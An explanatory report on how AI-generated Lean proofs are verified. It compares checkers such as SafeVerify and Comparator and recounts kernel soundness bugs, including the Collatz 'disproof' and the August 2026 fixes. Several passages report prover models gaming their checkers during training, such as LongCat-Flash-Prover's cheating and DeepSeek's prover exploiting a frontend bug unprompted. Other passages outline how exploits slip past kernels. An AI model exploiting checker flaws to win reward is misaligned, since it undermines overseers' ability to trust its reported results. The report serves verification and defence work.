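SafeVerify looks for every declaration in the target by its exact name, so it reported the helper as missing and rejected the whole submission, although the main theorem matched. Comparator checks only the theorems listed in its configuration and the definitions their statements use, and it accepted all seven.

The overall rate of seven errors in 999 understates the problem, because SafeVerify rejected seven (12%) of the 58 submissions it judged that `verify_proof` accepted. In training, such errors would deny valid proofs their reward and could teach a model to avoid private lemmas.

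AXLE's developers designed and ran this test, and they had an interest in showing that their faster tool gives the same answers as the others. They did configure `verify_proof` to compare statements as strictly as the other two tools do. More importantly, the sample contained no known attacks, so the test measures speed and false alarms on ordinary traffic but can't show which checker is hardest to fool. Hanson's exploit, on which SafeVerify and Comparator give different results, would have affected these figures only if someone had submitted it.

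### Training loops and final results

Limperg told Böving in October 2025 that reinforcement learning needed a fast checker. The graphics processors that run the model stand idle while Lean checks each batch of proofs, which wastes a lot of money. He asked for an option to trust Mathlib's compiled files and keep the library loaded between checks.

At that time, Böving measured that Comparator took 20 seconds to check a proof of an Erdős problem on a single processor core. Buzzard had feared it would take an hour and was satisfied with this speed for a check that one runs only once. Böving thought it was far too slow for training, which probably needed an answer in about a second.

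Comparator could run faster if the exporter presented each theorem from a trusted library as an axiom and added it to the permitted list, because the kernel would then not recheck the theorem's proof. Böving declined to build this into the official tool because it would make the claim that a proof had passed Comparator ambiguous. Limperg thought clear documentation would solve the problem. Niels Voss suggested giving any fast version a different name, so that a flaw in it would not damage trust in the full one.

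Rute expected others to build a fast version anyway, and worried that without one, labs would train their models against Lean's frontend and might not notice when the models learned to exploit it. Chris Bailey, who wrote nanoda, had predicted in Rute's earlier discussion that AI developers' needs would vary too much for a single tool, and that developers would put cost ahead of a standard whenever the two conflicted.

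By AXLE's measurements, one such machine would take about 39 minutes to check 1,000 submissions with `verify_proof`, 2.6 hours with SafeVerify and 10.7 hours with Comparator. Running Comparator only on the 58 proofs that `verify_proof` accepted would add roughly 37 minutes to the 39, if those proofs took average time to check.

Running the second check only on attempts that pass the first saves less computation as the model improves. When 98% of attempts pass the first check, as they did for LongCat-Flash-Prover while it was cheating, almost every attempt needs the second. A lab could then run the strict checker on a random sample. Rute proposed something similar in May 2025, with a fast check for every proof and a full check every night or week. If the full check rejects a proof that the fast one accepted, the lab has found either a bug or an exploit. A lab can learn from a sample that cheating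 has begun, but by then it will have rewarded the model for the cheats outside the sample.

Speed matters much less for a final result. A lab that announces a benchmark score or a solved problem has to check each proof only once, and making a false claim would be much worse than spending even ten minutes on each proof.

### Who uses which checker

People were slow to adopt Comparator. In *Does anyone use Comparator?*, Rute (2025) asked several AI developers and users about it in December 2025. Boris Alexeev checked his Lean proofs of Erdős problems by hand or with his own script, which he called "definitely easily exploitable". Zhu said that Seed-Prover, a prover he had worked on, had used neither Comparator nor SafeVerify. Its developers looked for errors, `sorry` warnings and unexpected axioms. For final results, they also tested whether the proved statement was equivalent by computation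 to the original, and inspected the few false alarms by hand.

Part of the problem was that Comparator was hard to set up. It ran only on Linux and needed a sandbox program called landrun and an exporter built for exactly the right version of Lean. Two days before posting the exploit, Hanson spent most of a day getting it to work. Morrison then arranged for every new version of Lean to come with matching releases of Comparator and the exporter. AXLE's users faced a similar restriction. The documentation in Axiom Math's *comparator* describes a slower, more thorough alternative to `verify_proof` that worked only with Lean 4.21.0.

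SafeVerify was easier to adopt. Besides the version for DeepSeek's proofs, its developer made versions for the older releases of Lean that Kimina and Seed-Prover had used. In *OEIS OPEN*, Adamczewski (2026) used SafeVerify for an Epoch AI benchmark of 492 open conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. To resolve a conjecture, a model must prove either it or its negation in Lean.

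Models taking the benchmark can run any command in their own Lean installation, so Adamczewski divided each attempt among three isolated containers without network access. The model works in the first container, and only its Lean source code is passed on. The second compiles that code with a clean copy of Lean. The third receives the compiled file and uses SafeVerify to compare it with a trusted copy of the statement. This separation prevents code that runs during the build from reaching the checker's files, a protection that SafeVerify doesn't provide. However, the third container loads an .olean file produced in the second, where the model's code ran, so malformed data remains a risk.

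Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 of the conjectures according to SafeVerify. Adamczewski then rechecked all of the model's submissions with Comparator, which lowered the count to 144. Comparator rejected the solutions to five conjectures whose Lean statements had an unusual defect, and accepted two proofs that SafeVerify had rejected only because it ran out of resources. Future versions of the benchmark will use Comparator.

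*Lean Eval*, a benchmark that Lean's developers maintain, counts a problem as solved only if Comparator accepts the solution, and always requires both the official kernel and nanoda to accept it. Participants write their proofs in separate files, and a fixed file that they are not supposed to edit connects these to the challenge. Problem statements may not import certain outside libraries that solutions may, which keeps the trusted part small. By December 2026, Comparator came with Lean as `lake comparator`, so users no longer had to build a matching exporter. `lake check`, which de Moura announced in October, also exports and rechecks a project inside a sandbox, but it is meant to recheck the project's own theorems, not to match them with a challenge.

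Even a one-time check of the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis took many hours. Sutherland (2026) published results in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* on the day of the announcement. By that evening, leanchecker had replayed every module and nanoda had accepted the full export, but the Comparator run was still in progress. A separate implementation of Comparator's statement matching, built into con-leche, had already confirmed that the five main theorems matched the challenge. Sutherland also found that Mathlib's 8,322 compiled files were byte-for-byte identical to the official copies.

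### What the verifier still has to trust

Comparator's guarantee depends on the challenge, everything the challenge imports and the project's build settings. It also assumes that nobody has compiled the solution on the same machine before, because an earlier build outside the sandbox could have changed the challenge. This worried Alexeev, who normally compiles a proof many times while working on it. Rute suggested keeping the challenge somewhere safe, such as an online repository, and running the final check on a fresh machine. Rute still recommended Comparator to people who couldn't avoid compiling the solution first, since an earlier build matters only against an attack that Rute considered beyond the AI of the time.

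Comparator also depends on its sandbox, landrun, being secure. The documentation from July 2026 includes an extra setting to guard against a known weakness in landrun that a later version of Linux was due to fix. Böving was also uneasy about letting a build write to `/dev` and invited suggestions for stricter permissions. Lean Eval's version of Comparator uses a different sandbox, bubblewrap.

Sandboxing and exporting don't protect against a kernel that accepts an invalid term. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) describes a kernel bug from July 2026 that a malicious proof could exploit even under Comparator. Nanoda did not have this bug, which is a reason to turn it on as a second kernel.

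Sometimes there is no challenge to compare with. Rute expected many AI-written proofs to arrive without one, so someone would have to extract the statement from the solution afterwards. Böving warned against automating this step, because the trusted file would then come from an untrusted source. Rute suggested restating the theorem independently, much as Irving had for Fermat's Last Theorem, and proving the new statement from the submitted theorem. Comparator can then check the extra proof together with the original.

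## False proofs that the kernel itself accepted

Replay and Comparator both send the finished proof through Lean's official kernel. If a bug makes that kernel accept an invalid term, a second run will usually accept it again. In July 2026 Lean's developers released fixes for two such bugs within six days. The second bug let a false proof pass Comparator.

### Free variables in an opaque value

Patrick Hulin found the first bug with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's developers fixed it in version 4.32.1 on 22 July. It concerned free variables, which are placeholders that Lean uses while it works on the inside of a function or proof. A finished declaration should contain none, because nothing determines what they stand for. The kernel checked theorems and definitions for free variables but, according to Lean's release notes (2026) for version 4.33.0, did not check opaque declarations,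 whose values proofs cannot unfold. The fix added the missing check.

A metaprogram could use the gap to make the kernel accept a proof of `False`, but only if it ran in the same process as the kernel. The Lean Language Reference points out that a metaprogram running there already has more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. Limperg's command is one of them. Comparator was safe because the submission's code never runs in the process that checks the proof.

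### The "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that halves a positive whole number if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds 1. Starting from 6, repeating this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1.

On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the conjecture is false. It contained no `sorry`. De Moura's postmortem gives the rest of the timeline. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's proof to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug. Lean's developers proposed a fix an hour later, Breitner reviewed it, and version 4.32.2 came out the same day.

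The bug was in the kernel's treatment of nested inductive types. The following definitions are valid and harmless, but they show where the problem arose:

```lean
inductive Tagged (tag : Nat) (α : Type) where
  | mk : α → Tagged tag α

inductive Tree where
  | leaf : Tree
  | node : Tagged 5 Tree → Tree
```

`Tree` is nested because its constructor `node` takes a value of another inductive type, `Tagged`, which contains a tree. To handle the nesting, the kernel generates an auxiliary type, a copy of `Tagged 5` specialized to trees, and checks it together with `Tree`. The copy's constructor takes only a tree, so the number 5 no longer appears. Programmers call a parameter like `tag` a phantom parameter because no constructor field mentions it.

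Before the fix, the kernel never type checked the arguments that disappeared in this way. That is harmless here because 5 is a natural number, but a metaprogram could send the kernel a declaration with an ill-typed expression in that position, and someone could use it to derive `False`. The fix makes the kernel check these arguments. A later change also rejects any declaration in which the new type appears with parameters other than its own, a related case that Adjedj had raised.

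Ordinary source code couldn't trigger the bug, because the elaborator checks the argument. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug? A wager*, co-author Thomas, who writes Lean metaprograms professionally, notes that anyone who writes Kumar's declaration as source code gets an error before it reaches the kernel. The untrusted elaborator was stricter than the kernel about this one mistake. Comparator doesn't elaborate the exported proof again, so it passed the declaration to the kernel unchanged.

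### Why nanoda accepted it too

Kumar's proof had also passed nanoda, the independent kernel that Comparator can run as a second check. Nanoda does check arguments to phantom parameters, but the copy that accepted the proof was a week old and had an unrelated bug in how it checked projections. A projection extracts one field from a structured value, such as the first component of a pair, and names the value's type. Old versions of nanoda did not verify that name. Jeremy Chen had reported the bug, and the fix came a week before Gopinathan's report.

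Getting a false proof past two kernels is usually hard, even if both have bugs. An attacker who has one false proof that only the official kernel accepts and another that only nanoda accepts gains nothing by putting both in the same file, because each kernel rejects the proof meant for the other. The phantom parameter bug removed this difficulty by leaving a position where the official kernel accepted any expression. Kumar's proof filled that position with an expression that an old version of nanoda wrongly accepted.

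Lean's release notes for version 4.32.2 (2026) therefore advise anyone who deals with malicious proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean. The nanoda fix was already several days old when Kumar published, so a current copy would have rejected his proof.

### Whether anyone stumbled on the bug

The exploit was almost certainly deliberate. Max writes that Kumar found the bug and used it "cheekily" in launching his company, which uses Candle, a verified proof checker he co-authored. A single expression is also unlikely to get a false proof past two separately written kernels by accident.

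The model's role is less clear. Kumar believes it was a coincidence that the bug surfaced around the time of the nanoda report, but he cannot rule out that the model had seen the report. Breitner suggested that both bugs surfaced in the same weeks because models had become strong enough to find them.

In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless explicitly asked to, only "publicity stunts" made to look otherwise. He is writing about bugs in kernels and other checkers, whereas the bug that DeepSeek's small prover had exploited without being asked was in the frontend. He can also speak only about cases that outsiders have seen. Max considers it unclear whether OpenAI found all the kernel bugs it later reported by looking for them, or whether some turned up when models cheated during training.

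### Nanoda, Lean4Lean and the Lean Kernel Arena

Bailey developed nanoda with support from the Lean FRO. In his announcement in the Zulip Chat Archive, he mentions a basic way to restrict which axioms a proof may use. In January 2024 Morrison was already asking how to run nanoda regularly on Mathlib.

*Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents a kernel of the same name, written in Lean, as the first complete checker for Lean 4 apart from the official C++ kernel. Lean4Lean could check all of Mathlib and ran 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel. Carneiro lists testing, independent reimplementation and formal verification as three ways to guard against mistakes in a kernel. He expects little from testing, because soundness bugs are rare and tend to occur where the developer never considered that something could go wrong.

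Writing the kernel in Lean makes it possible to prove theorems about it in Lean, but *Lean4Lean* acknowledges that there are reasons to choose another language for a truly independent checker. The Collatz incident exposed another limit on Lean4Lean's independence, because Carneiro had carried over the bug when he ported the official kernel's handling of inductive types. His verification work did not yet cover inductive types, and de Moura thinks that finishing that part would have revealed the bug.

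The Lean Kernel Arena is a public test suite that runs many checkers on the same exported proofs. Breitner counted 36 checkers there in December 2026. Each test states whether a correct kernel should accept or reject the file. One of them, Lean's *Test "level-imax-leq"*, is a 93-line proof of `False` that nanoda accepted until Bailey's program received a fix. It exploits the arithmetic of universe levels, the numbers that Lean uses to sort types. The level imax(u, v) is 0 if v is 0, and otherwise the larger of u and v. The proof needs the kernel to agree that

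imax(u, v) + 1 ≤ imax(u, v),

which is false for all u and v. With u = v = 0, for example, it says that 1 ≤ 0. A careless checker compares u and v on the two sides, finds them identical and overlooks the 1.

The Arena now also includes the Collatz exploit and Adjedj's related case. Its tests stop new kernels from repeating known mistakes, but Carneiro's doubt about testing still applies to mistakes nobody has thought of.

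### The bugs that OpenAI's models found

After the Collatz incident, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped the Lean FRO search the kernel for bugs with an AI model specialized in cybersecurity. The search led to six more fixes by the beginning of August. Lean's developers classify only one of the six as a soundness bug that could get a false proof past Comparator. In that case, the kernel failed to recognize that some universe levels can mean `Prop`. The others either needed a metaprogram in the kernel's process or had no known exploit. According to de Moura, nanoda caught all of them.

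Version 4.33.1, released on 21 August, closed three further routes to `False`. Selsam had reported all three.

One bug was in the kernel's test for whether two expressions are equal by computation. This test sometimes fails to recognize a true equality, which is normally harmless. To save time, the kernel stored successful results by merging expressions into groups. If it had found A equal to B and B equal to C, it treated A and C as equal, even if a direct test of A against C would have failed. The result of a test could therefore depend on which tests came before it. An OpenAI agent used this to construct two different proofs of `False`. The kernel now stores the result for each pair separately.

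Another bug involved proofs that contain data. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so the kernel must prevent anyone from reading data out of a proof. Otherwise one proof could contain 0 and another 1, and since the proofs are equal, 0 would equal 1. The kernel applies this rule only to propositions, so it first has to check whether a type is one. When that check got stuck, the kernel treated the type as not a proposition instead of rejecting the term, and so skipped the rule. Lean's developers fixed the check, then found a copy of the old code elsewhere in the kernel that needed the same fix.

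The last bug was in Lean's runtime, the low-level code that manages memory for every compiled Lean program. The runtime counts the references to each object with a 32-bit counter and frees the object's memory when the count reaches zero. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could create so many references that the counter overflowed. Lean would then free memory that the kernel was still using. Counters now freeze when they overflow.

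The table compares how the two other kernels fared. The entries on the August bugs come from Lean's release notes (2026) for version 4.33.1, except that Lean4Lean's use of the runtime follows from the language it is written in:

| Defect in the official kernel | Nanoda | Lean4Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked phantom arguments (July) | Does not have the bug | Had the same bug |
| Equality results that depend on earlier tests | Rejects both known exploits | Not reported |
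| Data read out of a proof | Accepted the same false proof | Probably does not have the bug |
| Overflowing reference counter | Not exposed | Runs on the same runtime |

The same release guards against bugs in GMP, the library that Lean uses for very large integers. GMP versions before 6.3.0 can produce wrong results in rare cases, and Lean's official Linux releases had included version 6.1.2. Lean now requires 6.3.0 and limits the size of the numbers that the kernel will compute.

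The Lean Language Reference describes these same three routes to `False` from August for version 4.34.0, which was released in September. Ilunga's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, published that month, relied on the substring bug, not on a kernel bug. Because of this bug, the compiled function could return a whole string where its formal definition gives an empty one. The proof used `native_decide` to bring in the compiled result, so its axiom report lists an extra axiom.

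### How much a second kernel adds

In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Lawrence Paulson (2026), who has worked for decades on the proof assistant Isabelle, questioned whether independent kernels are worth having. As of 30 July, he knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. He compared having an independent kernel to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find when the first one breaks down that the spare doesn't work either.

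The August bugs weaken this objection, because nanoda rejects most of the exploits, but they don't refute it entirely. People found these bugs by searching the official kernel with AI and then tried the exploits on nanoda, so no one discovered a false theorem through a nanoda rejection.

Suppose that each of two kernels has an exploitable bug on one day in ten. If, as one might hope, their bugs are independent, both kernels have one on only one day in a hundred, and even then an attacker needs a single proof that exploits both. A third such kernel would reduce the figure to one day in a thousand.

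Real kernels fail together more often than this. Lean4Lean shared a bug with the official kernel because it shared a design, and like any kernel written in Lean, it also depends on the official kernel's runtime. Nanoda shares neither the design nor the runtime, but it still accepted the August exploit, which read data out of a proof. Adding Lean4Lean to the official kernel would not have stopped the Collatz exploit, and adding nanoda would not have stopped the August one. Running all three would probably have stopped both, provided that nanoda was up to date.

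Nanoda's good record also comes from searches aimed at the official kernel. An attacker trying to get a false proof past both kernels would discard every exploit that nanoda rejects and keep looking. A training loop that rewards a proof only when both kernels accept it would do the same search automatically. A second kernel may therefore be more useful if a lab leaves it out of the reward and uses it only to audit accepted proofs, because training then never pushes the model towards false proofs that this kernel accepts.

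The danger to honest work is small because all three August exploits and the Collatz exploit need deliberately constructed input. In his Xena post, Buzzard rejects both the view that one soundness bug makes Lean verification uninformative and the view that verification guarantees a correct paper. Three of the papers OpenAI released in October have since been retracted because of a sign error, and none of the three came with Lean code.

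### Verified kernels

Paulson's preferred remedy is a smaller kernel. Isabelle builds inductive types and recursive functions from a few basic principles, so a mistake in that construction cannot produce a contradiction. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for inductive types, and the Collatz bug was in the code that implements them.

Breitner wrote a tool, lean-inductive-models, that does something similar for Lean. It reconstructs any inductive declaration from five basic types and proves that the reconstruction obeys the expected rules. It catches both exploits of the equality bug. The tool came out of a larger experiment, which he began on 30 July, to build a version of nanoda that would justify each of its steps in set theory. He abandoned the experiment because the extra bookkeeping made it too slow.

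His next kernel, con-leche, comes with a single proof that every environment it accepts has a model in set theory. As de Moura explains, this means con-leche cannot accept a proof of `False` if the set theory is consistent. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. Con-leche executes about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel when checking Mathlib.

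The official kernel checked this proof, so a kernel bug could in principle undermine it. De Moura is more concerned about Lean's compiler and runtime, which con-leche depends on but the proof doesn't cover. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and a further proof shows that the translation, con-ron, follows con-leche's algorithm. A fault in Lean's runtime is very unlikely to appear in Rust's as well, so running both con-leche and con-ron gives strong protection against such faults.

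### What Comparator runs by default

At the end of July, Lean's instructions for Comparator described nanoda as optional, and the sample configuration left it off. Anyone who copied that configuration was not protected against the Collatz exploit until they updated Lean. After the incident, the Lean FRO turned nanoda on by default on comparator.live, a website that runs Comparator. It also began following nanoda's changes daily, so that Comparator and Lean Eval get fixes promptly.

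Since October, users have been able to recheck their own projects with `lake check --paranoid`. It runs the official kernel, nanoda, Lean4Lean, con-leche and con-ron, along with a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects corrupted memory. De Moura asks users to report any proof the kernels disagree on. He also warns that the current method will not scale to the largest projects. One repository has more than 50 million lines of Lean, and people are proposing libraries with over a billion. The Lean FRO is working on a more compact export format and on ways to recheck only what has changed.

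Checking a proof with more kernels doesn't help if the formal statement is wrong. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, tested this with the Goldbach conjecture, which says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis wrote a misleading Lean version that replaces the equation with a subtraction. Lean's subtraction on natural numbers gives 0 when the result would be negative, so the pair 3 and 3 satisfies the condition for every even number from 6 upwards. A website that runs six kernel checks reported that all of them had accepted the proof. Karazoupis then tested 999,998 even numbers, and 3 + 3 gave the right sum only for 6.

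Max and Thomas have bet $256 on whether a false proof will fool experts as well. Max wins if, within a year, an AI-generated Lean proof passes Comparator and experienced Lean users need at least 48 hours to find the flaw, in either the statement or Lean itself. He expects this because reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat. Thomas also expects models to cheat, but thinks people will notice sooner. An exported proof contains no code that can run, so experts can load it into a fresh copy of Lean and test it in many ways. Kumar's declaration fails one of the simplest tests, which is to write it out as source code and let Lean elaborate it.
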